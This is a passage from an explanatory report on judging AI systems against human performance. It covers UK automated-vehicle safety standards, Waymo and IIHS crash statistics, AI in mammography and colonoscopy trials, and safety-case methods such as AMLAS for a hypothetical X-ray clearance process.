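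People who gave evidence to Britain's Department for Transport in 2025 saw this problem. The department's summary reports that 85 percent of those who answered wanted a principle on equality and fairness. Several said that the cars' vision systems might fail to recognise wheelchair users, children or people with darker skin. The Law Commissions had expected the standard to ensure that no existing group faced greater risks than it does now. The draft principle is weaker, since it asks cars only to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". Under it, the invented city could argue that ten extra deaths outside the cars are proportionate to 40 fewer inside them.

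It would be better to make protecting each group a separate requirement. The city's developer might find that slowing down near crossings cuts pedestrian deaths from 50 to 35 but makes journeys slightly longer. Both the reasonable-practicability rule and a requirement to leave no group worse off would require this change, but a rule based on total deaths would not, because the fleet already meets it.

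Averages also don't show what kinds of mistakes a system makes. One respondent in the Department for Transport's summary worried that automated cars vary less than people and so might be "consistently wrong in certain scenarios". If a human driver misreads an unusual junction, other drivers usually don't, but a whole fleet of automated cars may. Some harms don't appear in crash statistics. Streetsblog USA mentions Waymo cars that blocked emergency vehicles and passed school buses. Other road users have had a lifetime to learn what mistakes human drivers make, but have no such experience with software.

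Shared software can also cause many deaths at once. A fault that kills one person a week and a faulty update with a 1 percent yearly chance of killing 5,200 people both cause an average of 52 deaths a year. Few regulators would treat them alike, because a sudden disaster can overwhelm hospitals, while weekly deaths give engineers a chance to find the fault. The nuclear regulator has a separate limit for accidents that kill 100 people or more, and expects their probability at a new site to be below 1 in 100,000 a year. Human drivers are not a useful benchmark for this kind of risk, because millions of them never make the same mistake at once. An absolute limit on fleet-wide failures is more suitable, though it may be impossible to calculate whether a learned system meets it.

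Finally, a good average safety record can excuse bad driving. Society punishes people who kill through dangerous driving, however many safe miles they have driven. The Law Commissions point out that a standard based on the average driver would accept an occasional crash of the kind a drunk driver causes. In *A Reasonable Driver Standard for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2023), the engineer Philip Koopman and the lawyer William Widen argue that the law should instead judge a computer driver by the standard it applies to a person. They would hold the manufacturer liable if a human who drove the same way would be negligent, even if the fleet is safer than human drivers overall.

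A regulator can punish every such crash without keeping a life-saving fleet off the road, though defenders of averages may argue otherwise. The commissions recommended that the regulator be able to fine a company or order improvements after a single incident, and that the fleet keep its authorisation as long as it met the overall standard and the incident was unlikely to recur often enough to change that. This separates two decisions that the debate often confuses: whether to allow the cars on the road, which depends largely on total harm, and whether a victim has a claim, which depends on what one car did.

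### Who sets the bar

Engineers can estimate how many people a fleet will kill, but their training gives them no special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable. The Law Commissions concluded that this is a political question for ministers, who answer to voters, and most of their respondents agreed. Insurers added that ministers should rely on a specialist regulator to judge what any particular vehicle can do. The developer knows the most about the car but profits from an early release, which is a good reason not to let it set its own risk limit.

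Parliament largely followed this advice. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the transport secretary must consult bodies that represent the industry, road users and road safety, and the principles take effect only if both Houses approve them. Formal consultation can still miss people. Of the 80 responses the Department for Transport received in 2025, seven came from vehicle developers or manufacturers and none from disability groups, although many respondents worried about how the cars would treat disabled people. The workshops were a sensible addition because members of the public rarely answer a 39-question call for evidence.

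Some also dispute whether the decision should be national. The government will issue the permits for driverless passenger services in London, but needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) argues that the city should have the power to license these services. The committee is not convinced that safety results from American cities will carry over to London's crowded and irregular streets. It also heard a former head of transport in San Francisco question the operators' safety claims about that city.

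Londoners have a strong claim to a say, because they will bear the risk and know which junctions are dangerous. But if every city set its own standard for safe driving, each would have to judge it on a small local sample of crashes, and would need years of data to learn anything about deaths. A national minimum would let regulators pool the evidence. A city could still refuse a service that met the minimum, for example because the cars had never driven on streets like its own.

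## How do AI systems compare with people so far?

Whichever human benchmark a regulator or city chooses, a fair comparison measures people and machines on the same task under the same conditions, with the same definition of a bad outcome and the same threshold for reporting it. To show that an AI system is no worse than people, evaluators must also decide beforehand how much worse they would accept.

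Small differences in definition can distort the comparison. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company's records count its own vehicles, so the matching human figure has to count vehicles too. According to Waymo, American police reports for 2022 give 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet as safe as human drivers would look about 75 percent more dangerous if its rate of crashed vehicles were compared with the human rate of crashes.

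Towing causes a similar problem. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Companies fetch any car that can't resume driving itself, even after a bump that a person would drive away from. Greater damage is unlikely to explain the difference, because the automated cars were more often the ones standing still when hit. When Jang treated every tow as a sign of a serious crash, reversing accidents made up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for automated cars as for people. No serious reversing accidents remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

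### No worse, within a margin

Suppose a hospital's radiologists miss 10 percent of tumours, and the hospital would accept a cheaper diagnostic agent that missed up to 3 percentage points more. Those 3 points are the margin. The agent is non-inferior if the evidence shows, at the chosen level of confidence, that its miss rate exceeds the radiologists' by no more than the margin.

The hospital first gives the agent and the radiologists 100 scans each, all with tumours. The agent misses 11 and the radiologists miss 10. The difference is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the two are equally good. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the result, runs from 7.5 percentage points in the agent's favour to 9.5 against it, so the agent could be missing nearly twice as many tumours as the radiologists.

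With 4,000 scans each and the same miss rates, the interval runs from 0.3 points in the agent's favour to 2.3 points against it. The whole interval now lies within the margin, so the agent passes, although it is probably slightly worse.

The hospital has to set the margin before testing, because otherwise someone could have proposed a margin of 10 points after the first test and declared success. It also has to compare every new agent with the same baseline. If each agent may instead be 3 points worse than the one it replaces, four replacements could raise the miss rate from 10 to 22 percent even though each one passed.

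### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, has published an independent comparison for driving. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used the crash reports that companies with automated cars had to file with the federal government from July 2021 to December 2024. The rules then covered almost any contact, so the reports include a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers don't report such minor contact to the police. More than half of all American crashes go unreported, including about a third of those with injuries.

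The researchers therefore had to work out which of the companies' crashes a person would have reported. They removed duplicates from 1,692 records, which left 977 incidents. They then dropped 239 that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. They also dropped two that had no usable description.

That left 736 crashes. The three researchers read the company's account of each one and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand. They answered yes for 80, maybe for 79 and no for 577. They counted every "maybe" as reportable, which makes the automated cars look less safe. Of the resulting 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo's cars, and in 64 of those the car had no human driver.

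Waymo's driverless cars covered 49.957 million miles in the four cities studied. Over the same years, people in those urban areas drove about 222 billion miles, not counting motorways, and had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements. The rates per million miles are

64 / 49.957 = 1.28 for Waymo

901,525 / 221,992 = 4.06 for people

The ratio is 0.32, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower than the human rate. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's count of 64 crashes, because the human count is so large. A standard approximation for the 95 percent interval divides and multiplies the ratio by e^(1.96/√N), where N is the number of crashes. With 64 crashes, that factor is 1.28, and the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.40, a reduction of 60 to 75 percent.

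Fourteen of the 64 crashes injured someone, a rate of 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.49 for human drivers. That is an 81 percent reduction, with an interval of 68 to 89 percent by the same formula. At human rates, the cars would have had about 203 crashes, 74 of them with injuries. It is unclear from the reports whether anyone was hurt in seven more of Waymo's crashes. If all seven are counted as injury crashes, the reduction is still 72 percent.

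The result depends heavily on the screening. Waymo's driverless cars account for 372 of the 736 crashes, and counting them all would give a rate of 7.4 per million miles, 83 percent above the human rate. But the true rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they judged too minor, or nearly half.

They also checked how often the federal files record police involvement, and found it in 16 percent of the crashes they had judged unreportable, 42 percent of those they were unsure about and 68 percent of the rest. If those shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the police were involved in about 83 of the crashes, which would still put Waymo 59 percent below the human rate. This check matters because the companies write the accounts themselves and leave things out. Jang had a language model apply a similar test to the accounts. Of 512 crashes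 in which the company had named a police agency elsewhere on the form, the model labelled 237 unreportable because the account had no mention of the police.

The results differ a good deal between cities:

| | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76 percent |
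| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35 percent |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71 percent |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3 percent |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68 percent |

The Austin figure means almost nothing. People would have had 1.9 crashes over the same distance and Waymo had two, so its true rate could be anything from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times as high. (The institute's press release, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), gives 4 percent instead of 3, a difference of rounding.)

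In San Francisco, the interval runs from a 4 percent to a 56 percent reduction. The human crash rate used for comparison may be too low, because it covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo operated mainly in the city itself. The official estimate of human mileage in the area also rose by 29 percent in 2024, though the number of crashes fell slightly. Teoh and colleagues suspect an error or a change in how the state reports its figures.

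No comparable rate exists for any other company, because firms must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. Cruise had 41 reportable driverless crashes, 32 of them in San Francisco. Its cars did better than the area's human drivers if they drove more than about 13 million driverless miles there, and worse if they drove fewer. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles by month and place. They also say that people cannot keep reading every crash account by hand as fleets grow, and the head of the institute thinks the current system cannot adequately monitor a large expansion.

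### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's safety page covers far more driving, 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in the same four cities and Atlanta. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes in which an airbag went off were also 82 percent rarer, and those with a serious injury or a death were 95 percent rarer. The company reports 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86 percent fewer involving cyclists. The cyclist figure adds to the IIHS study, in which Waymo had only three such crashes, too few to show whether it was better or worse than people. In Austin, over 21 million miles, injury crashes were 84 percent rarer.

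Waymo does best at junctions, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles compared with the 404 expected from its benchmark. It does less well in rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected, and these now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. The other driver usually seems to be at fault for failing to stop. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes across all driverless operators, the automated car was hit about eight times for every time it hit another vehicle. An automated car could still be partly to blame for being hit if it brakes abruptly. IIHS estimated that Waymo's rate of being hit from behind was 40 percent below the human rate, but with only 13 such crashes, the uncertainty interval barely includes no difference.

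Waymo chose its own benchmark. It compares its cars with all human drivers on ordinary streets in the same counties, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Both adjustments are reasonable, and together they have a large effect. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than five times the IIHS figure of 1.27. Correcting for unreported crashes raises the human rate by a factor of only about 1.5, so most of the gap must come from the choice of streets and the mileage estimates.

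Waymo has a lower injury crash rate than people, even on the least favourable number from each source. Its own count in San Francisco, which includes minor and alleged injuries, is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 47 percent below the lower IIHS figure for people. The choice of benchmark therefore affects only the size of the reduction.

### Drunk drivers, empty cars and easy roads

Both comparisons use the average human driver, drunk drivers included. Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But given the IIHS ratio of 0.32, careful drivers would have to crash less than a third as often as the average driver to match Waymo's rate. If they crash half as often as the average, Waymo's rate is still 37 percent below theirs.

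Another objection is that Waymo's injury count is low partly because about half of its cars in the IIHS crashes were empty and had no occupants to injure. In a set of 167 more serious driverless crashes from all operators, Jang found that 44 percent of those with an occupied automated car injured someone, compared with 14 percent of those with an empty one. Among similarly serious crashes of human drivers, the share was 66 percent. Jang attributes about 42 percent of the apparent difference in severity to the empty cars. Applying the same pattern to the IIHS study as a rough correction raises Waymo's injury crashes from 14 to 22, the number expected if every car had carried someone. The reduction in injury crashes then shrinks from 81 to about 71 percent.

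Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the result. But empty cars add traffic, and Teoh and colleagues warn that this could reduce or even reverse the benefit. A reversal seems unlikely for injuries. Because their injury-crash rate is 82 percent lower, robotaxis would have to drive more than five times as far as the cars they replaced before they caused more injury crashes.

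It is less clear whether the results would carry over to other places. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' complaint that the cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped. None of the five cities gets much snow, and both comparisons leave out motorways. The cars may do equally well in a northern winter, but miles driven in Phoenix cannot establish that. Waymo's record also reflects professional maintenance and remote staff who advise a car when its software cannot interpret a scene with confidence, so another company could not expect the same results from the software alone.

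### What the record shows about deaths

None of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study was fatal. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 22 per billion miles. At that rate, the expected number over 50 million miles is 1.1, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of having none. The absence of fatal crashes is therefore very weak evidence that the fleet is safer than human drivers.

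At the same rate, human drivers would have about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. Waymo says its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths, so it does not yet publish one. Its other figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or a death, where the benchmark predicts 58. So at most three were fatal, apart from any for which the company could not get a police report. Chance could easily explain a total of three, since a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15 percent of the time. It would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time, and one or none about 2 percent of the time.

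If Waymo's cars are involved in half as many fatal crashes per mile as human drivers, the fleet would need to drive about 560 million miles to show it, according to Kalra and Paddock's formula. That is roughly twice what the fleet had driven by June. A larger true difference would take fewer miles to show.

A 95 percent reduction in crashes that seriously injure or kill already makes a higher death rate unlikely, since fatal crashes have much in common with nearly fatal ones. Waymo also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had caused it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, although they come from the company's own simulator. A rare kind of failure that is usually fatal might still not show up in either the crash data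 or the simulations.

Comparisons of deaths also depend on which crashes are counted. In August 2026 a car in Dallas struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police, and he died (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Waymo's comparisons include every crash in which something hits its car, whoever is at fault, so this one would count against Waymo if they covered Dallas. This is consistent with the human figures, which also include blameless drivers.

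### One radiologist with AI, or two without

Waymo's record comes close to a test of an AI system acting alone. The best trials in medicine compare clinicians who use AI with clinicians who don't, so they can't show how the AI would perform by itself. Suppose an AI system and a radiologist each miss 10 tumours in 100. If they miss different ones, and the hospital follows up whatever either of them finds, together they miss none. If the radiologist always agrees with the AI, together they miss 10. If the radiologist dismisses some of the AI's correct findings, the pair may do worse than the AI alone.

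The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast screening by randomly assigning 105,934 women to one of two groups. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other, an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

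The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one due, or within two years of the last screening. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20 percent, so the trial had to rule out a rate with AI more than 1.2 times the rate without it. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore narrowly showed non-inferiority, though it would not have done so with a margin of 15 percent.

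AusDoc's headline reports this as a 12 percent cut in interval cancers, which the trial did not establish. The confidence interval includes 1 (no difference), so chance could easily explain the result. Based on the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, there were about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it.

The clearer gain was in sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, which was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. The share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5 percent in both groups. Citing earlier reports on the trial, Kohli (2026) adds in *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* that radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do. For a country short of radiologists, that reduction would be a good result even if AI found no extra cancers, as long as screening stayed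 as safe.

Going by these figures, screening found about 76 more cancers with AI than without (338 against 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Some might never have caused any trouble, and those women would have been treated unnecessarily. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell how many cancers were of each kind.

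A radiologist looked at every mammogram in the trial by Gommers and colleagues, so the results don't show how the AI would perform without one. The stored risk scores can't show this either, because when the AI flagged a spot that the radiologists dismissed, the woman normally had no biopsy, and nobody found out at the time whether the AI was right. A hospital that wanted the AI to clear low-risk mammograms by itself would need a new trial in which the AI did so.

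### When AI makes no difference

Results from colonoscopy are less favourable. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can draw a box around anything on the live video that resembles a polyp. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

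| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |

The software made no significant difference to the experienced doctors, who had each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with it, and the improvement remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age, sex and reason for the examination. But the doctors were not randomly assigned, and the less experienced doctors' phase with AI came on average 11 months after their first phase, so ordinary practice may have helped. The doctors also estimated polyp sizes themselves, and beginners may overestimate them.

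An earlier randomised trial, *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, also showed no significant gain in the detection of adenomas, a common type of precancerous polyp. Experienced doctors found adenomas in 44 percent of patients with AI and 43 percent without it. Less experienced doctors found them in 42 percent with AI and 27 percent without it, but they examined so few patients that chance could explain even this gap. An Italian trial of similar design had shown a rise from 40 to 54 percent with AI.

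A hospital can't assume that giving a doctor AI software will help. The benefit depends on who the doctor is and whether they act on what the software shows. Pedersen and colleagues mention that some doctors found the software's alarm sound disturbing and its false alarms tiring, and that experienced doctors may have been less willing to use it.

### The benchmark moves

Human performance also changes, partly because of AI. On the road, people are performing better as cars improve. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million of Waymo's driverless miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries than human drivers overall. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have aids such as automatic emergency braking,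 it had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims.

Waymo's advantage hardly shrinks against drivers of the newest cars, but the same numbers imply that those drivers made roughly 14 percent fewer property claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general. That difference matters little for a fleet like Waymo's, but a competitor whose cars were 10 percent safer than the average driver, the example in Kalra and Groves' model, would be more dangerous than a person in a new car.

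Jang points out in the same paper that the automated cars change too, and more abruptly than a population of drivers does. Waymo's totals combine every version it has run without a driver. Most of the miles are recent, so the totals mainly describe recent software, but a dangerous new release could take some time to show up in them.

In medicine, the human benchmark may be falling. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that Polish doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using it for other patients. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, according to HMP Global Learning Network, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software may look less carefully without it.

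The study was observational. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop. For example, if the doctors tended to use AI for the patients most likely to have polyps, they would find fewer polyps in the remaining patients even if their skill had not changed.

The Norwegian result may be compatible with the Polish one. The Norwegian trial found no significant change in doctors' performance between the period before the software arrived and the period after it was removed. But it did not establish non-inferiority, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients,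 while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary.

If the Polish drop is real, it could distort later comparisons. A future system that performed the whole examination itself and found adenomas in 25 percent of patients would do worse than the doctors of a few years ago but better than today's doctors, even if the system had not improved. Today's doctors would also be a weaker backup if the system failed.

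A hospital can guard against this by measuring its doctors' unaided detection rate before it introduces AI and keeping that figure as the minimum for any later system. It can also have doctors do randomly chosen examinations without AI to check whether their skill has declined. A transport regulator should instead raise its human benchmark as ordinary cars improve.

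## How is a high-stakes process broken into steps and argued safe?

A hospital that has measured its radiologists' miss rate knows what an AI system has to match. The hospital still has to work out where the system would fit into its work, what could go wrong there, and what evidence would show that the new process is safe enough. Safety engineers usually start by describing the existing process. They divide it into steps, assign each step to a person, a machine or both, and look for hazards in each one.

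Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to clear normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. Radiologists now read every X-ray, and patients wait two weeks for a result. If the system cleared the normal ones, radiologists could read the rest much sooner. The hospital and its figures are invented.

### What people actually do

Under the existing process, at least on paper, a radiographer takes the X-ray, a radiologist reads it, and a report goes to the patient's family doctor. Real work is often messier. Habli and colleagues give the example of intravenous drugs in intensive care, where the written procedure requires a nurse to have a prescription before starting. In an emergency, or when the doctor is busy, the nurse may start on the doctor's spoken instruction and get the prescription afterwards. An AI system that required an electronic prescription first would comply with the procedure but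 delay urgent treatment.

Someone who watched the X-ray department for a few weeks might find that radiologists do more than read images. One notices that a referral letter mentions coughing up blood, and orders a CT scan even though the X-ray looks normal. Another realises that an image can't belong to the patient named on it, because last year's X-ray showed a pacemaker and this one doesn't. If the hospital used AI to replace only the reading, it would lose both safeguards.

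The hospital therefore plans five steps. A radiographer confirms who the patient is, then takes the X-ray. Ordinary software checks whether the X-ray is eligible for automatic clearance. Two AI programs from different suppliers read the eligible ones, and if both find nothing wrong, software sends the family doctor a normal report. A radiologist reads all the other X-rays.

The eligibility check enforces the operating domain, which the hospital limits to front-view X-rays of standing adults, taken on three approved scanners. There must also be no history of lung cancer and no mention of coughing up blood. Excluding cases that mention coughing up blood restores one of the lost safeguards. Software can check each of these conditions, but it could not check a vaguer one such as "patients in reasonable health".

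### Hazards and error budgets

The main hazard is that the process clears an X-ray that needs follow-up. A second is that it sends radiologists so many normal X-rays that urgent ones have to wait. The hospital needs a requirement for each hazard, because a program could avoid the first by never clearing anything.

Habli and colleagues show how to write such requirements for a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires. The hazards are that the emergency services miss a fire or go to one that doesn't exist. To limit missed fires, the system must detect 95 percent of the active fires in its images, locate each to within 200 metres and alert the emergency services within three hours of the fire's start. To limit needless callouts, it must raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month. Engineers must divide the three hours among the wait for the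 satellite to pass overhead, the network's analysis and the message to the ground.

The hospital can divide its errors in the same way. Suppose 50,000 X-rays a year fall within the operating domain, and 5,000 of them need follow-up. The hospital decides that the process may wrongly clear at most 50 a year, or 1 percent of the 5,000, and gives each step a share:

| Step | Hazard | Budget per year | Fallback | Check |
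|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm identity (radiographer) | The X-ray is under the wrong name | 2 | Hold it until someone confirms the name | Audit a random sample of records |
| Take the X-ray (radiographer and software) | A poor image hides the problem | 5 | Take it again | Radiologists grade a sample of accepted images |
| Check eligibility (ordinary software) | An ineligible X-ray reaches the AI programs | 3 | Send it to a radiologist if any information is missing | Submit X-rays that are known to be ineligible |
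| Read the X-ray (two AI programs) | Both programs miss the problem | 35 | Send it to a radiologist if either program flags it | Test both programs on the same X-rays |
| Send the report (software) | A flagged X-ray gets a normal report | 5 | Hold the report if the records disagree | Follow test cases from scanner to family doctor |

Reading gets the largest share because it is the hardest step to improve. For the second hazard, the hospital requires the programs to clear at least 20,000 of the 45,000 normal X-rays.

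Adding up the budgets is safe even if the errors are related, because the total number of wrongly cleared X-rays can't exceed the sum of the errors at each step. Multiplying miss rates is safe only if the errors are independent, as with the car's two pedestrian detectors. Suppose the first AI program misses 2 percent of the X-rays that need follow-up and the second misses 5 percent. With independent errors, together they miss

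0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent. That is five X-rays a year, far below the budget of 35.

But some problems are harder to see than others. Suppose that in 500 of the 5,000 X-rays the problem is small or hidden behind the heart. The first program misses 90 of these and 10 of the other 4,500. The second misses 200 of the hard ones and 50 of the others. Their overall miss rates are still 2 and 5 percent. Even if their errors are independent within each group, they both miss about 0.18 × 0.40 × 500 = 36 of the hard X-rays, and almost none of the others. That raises the joint miss rate from 0.1 to 0.7 percent, which puts the reading step just over its budget. In the worst case, the second program would miss all 100 X-rays a year that the first one misses.

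The hospital therefore has to test the two programs on the same X-rays and count how many both miss. If the test includes about 430 X-rays that need follow-up and the programs never both miss the same one, the rule of three would support a joint miss rate of at most 0.7 percent. The sample must contain hard cases in their usual proportion.

### Joining claims to evidence

These tests and decisions become a safety case when an argument connects them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

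The hospital's main claim is that automatic clearance is acceptably safe for eligible patients at this hospital. It argues that this is true if the following claims are true:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly clearing 50 X-rays a year is acceptable | Patients gain more from faster results than they lose from these errors | Radiologists' miss rate, data on harm from delays, consultation with patients |
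| The list of hazards is complete enough | People who know the work looked for hazards in several different ways | Observation of the department, past incidents, records of the hazard review |
| Each step stays within its budget | Each test would probably have revealed a higher error rate | Results of the five checks, and a record of how testers chose the cases |
| The process remains safe when something fails | A radiologist can read any X-ray that the software cannot handle | Trial shutdowns, staffing plans |

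A safety case often fails because its evidence, even if accurate, doesn't support its claim. For example, a supplier's accurate test results from another country may not support a claim about this hospital's patients and scanners. Habli and colleagues mark such points in their diagrams and attach a separate argument for trusting them. They do this for the list of hazards, since even perfect tests of every listed hazard would not reveal one that nobody thought of.

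The structure also shows which checks to repeat when part of the process changes. If the hospital replaces a scanner, it must repeat the checks on image quality and reading, but the audit of patients' names remains valid.

British nuclear regulators adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Other industries followed after their own disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion in 1988 and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. In each case, regulators moved from prescribing rules to setting goals. Habli and colleagues give two reasons for this, which also apply to AI: companies know their own technology best, and detailed rules fall behind when technology changes quickly.

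### From a hazard to a trained model

A supplier can't train a neural network on a requirement like "miss at most 35 X-rays a year together with a program you have never seen". Researchers at the University of York developed a six-stage method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to connect such requirements to the work of building a model.

The first stage, scoping, establishes how the model could contribute to a hazard, and the second turns this into requirements for the model. For example, the first program might have to find 98 percent of problems, even in slightly underexposed images. In the third stage, developers justify their data, which should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Ten thousand X-rays of healthy students would be accurate but not relevant. The fourth stage covers training, the fifth tests whether the model meets its requirements,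 and the sixth checks that it still does within the hospital's real systems.

Habli and colleagues illustrate the training stage with a program that recommends doses of a blood-pressure drug for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in dose can cause dangerously high or low blood pressure. In 2,160 recorded decisions, doctors had made a large change 3 percent of the time, but the program recommended one 35 percent of the time. The researchers gave the program information about relative changes in dose and added a penalty to its training objective:

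λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for changes of up to 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute and grows steadily above that, and λ sets its weight. After retraining, the program recommended large changes 8 percent of the time. This was a big improvement, and it came from tracing a clinical hazard to a line in the training objective. But the rate is still nearly three times that of the doctors, so developers would have to explain in a safety case why the remaining large changes are acceptable or add a check that blocks them.

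Researchers have also tested networks by gradually adding haze, blur or changes in contrast to images. The most accurate network on slightly hazy images was not always the most accurate on very hazy ones. A hospital that compared suppliers' programs using perfect X-rays could therefore choose the wrong one for its older scanners.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component, while the BIG argument, which Habli and colleagues published in 2025, is a plan for the whole safety case. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, meaning that the case should address trade-offs between safety and values such as fairness and privacy, connect the technical work to its social setting, and build on established safety engineering. An ethical argument at the top depends on an argument about the whole system, which depends on arguments about each model. General-purpose models get a separate kind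 of argument because their developers don't know how people will use them.

The ethical argument includes a claim that benefits and risks are fairly distributed, and that no group bears the risk without any of the benefit. In the X-ray example, suppose the two programs jointly miss 30 problems a year, 20 in the few patients with severely curved spines. The reading step is within its budget, but the fairness claim is probably false. The hospital could exclude these patients from automatic clearance, but they would then wait longer for results.

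So far, the BIG argument is more useful as a checklist than as proof that the approach works. Habli and colleagues illustrate its parts with different systems, including the satellite, the sepsis program and a robot that helps people get dressed. They say the field urgently needs case studies of real AI systems.

### When nobody knows the right answer

In the X-ray example, doctors can eventually find out whether a patient had a tumour. Lee and colleagues apply their method to scoring suppliers' bids for government contracts, where there is no such answer to find. Two people typically score each bid independently and then settle their differences. A pilot system replaced one of them with GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The model received the bid and the scoring criteria but no training on past decisions, since such training might have inflated its agreement with the human reviewers.

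The researchers compared how consistently human-AI pairs and all-human pairs scored 200 synthetic bids. Inconsistency was 2.8 percent for the human-AI pairs and 3.0 percent for the all-human pairs. The limit they had set in advance was 5 percent. They conclude that the human-AI process is no worse than the human one and that the government can safely adopt it, with continued monitoring.

The numbers are too small to show that the AI-human pair is better. If "inconsistency" means the share of bids on which the reviewers disagreed, each figure represents about six bids. The 95 percent interval for the AI-human pair would then run from about 1 to 6 percent, which includes values above the limit. The estimate could be more precise if the figure is an average difference in scores, and Lee and colleagues report 95 percent confidence that it is below the limit. But the limit applies only to the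 AI-human figure, so a pair with 4.9 percent inconsistency would pass even though that is over 60 percent more than the figure for two humans.

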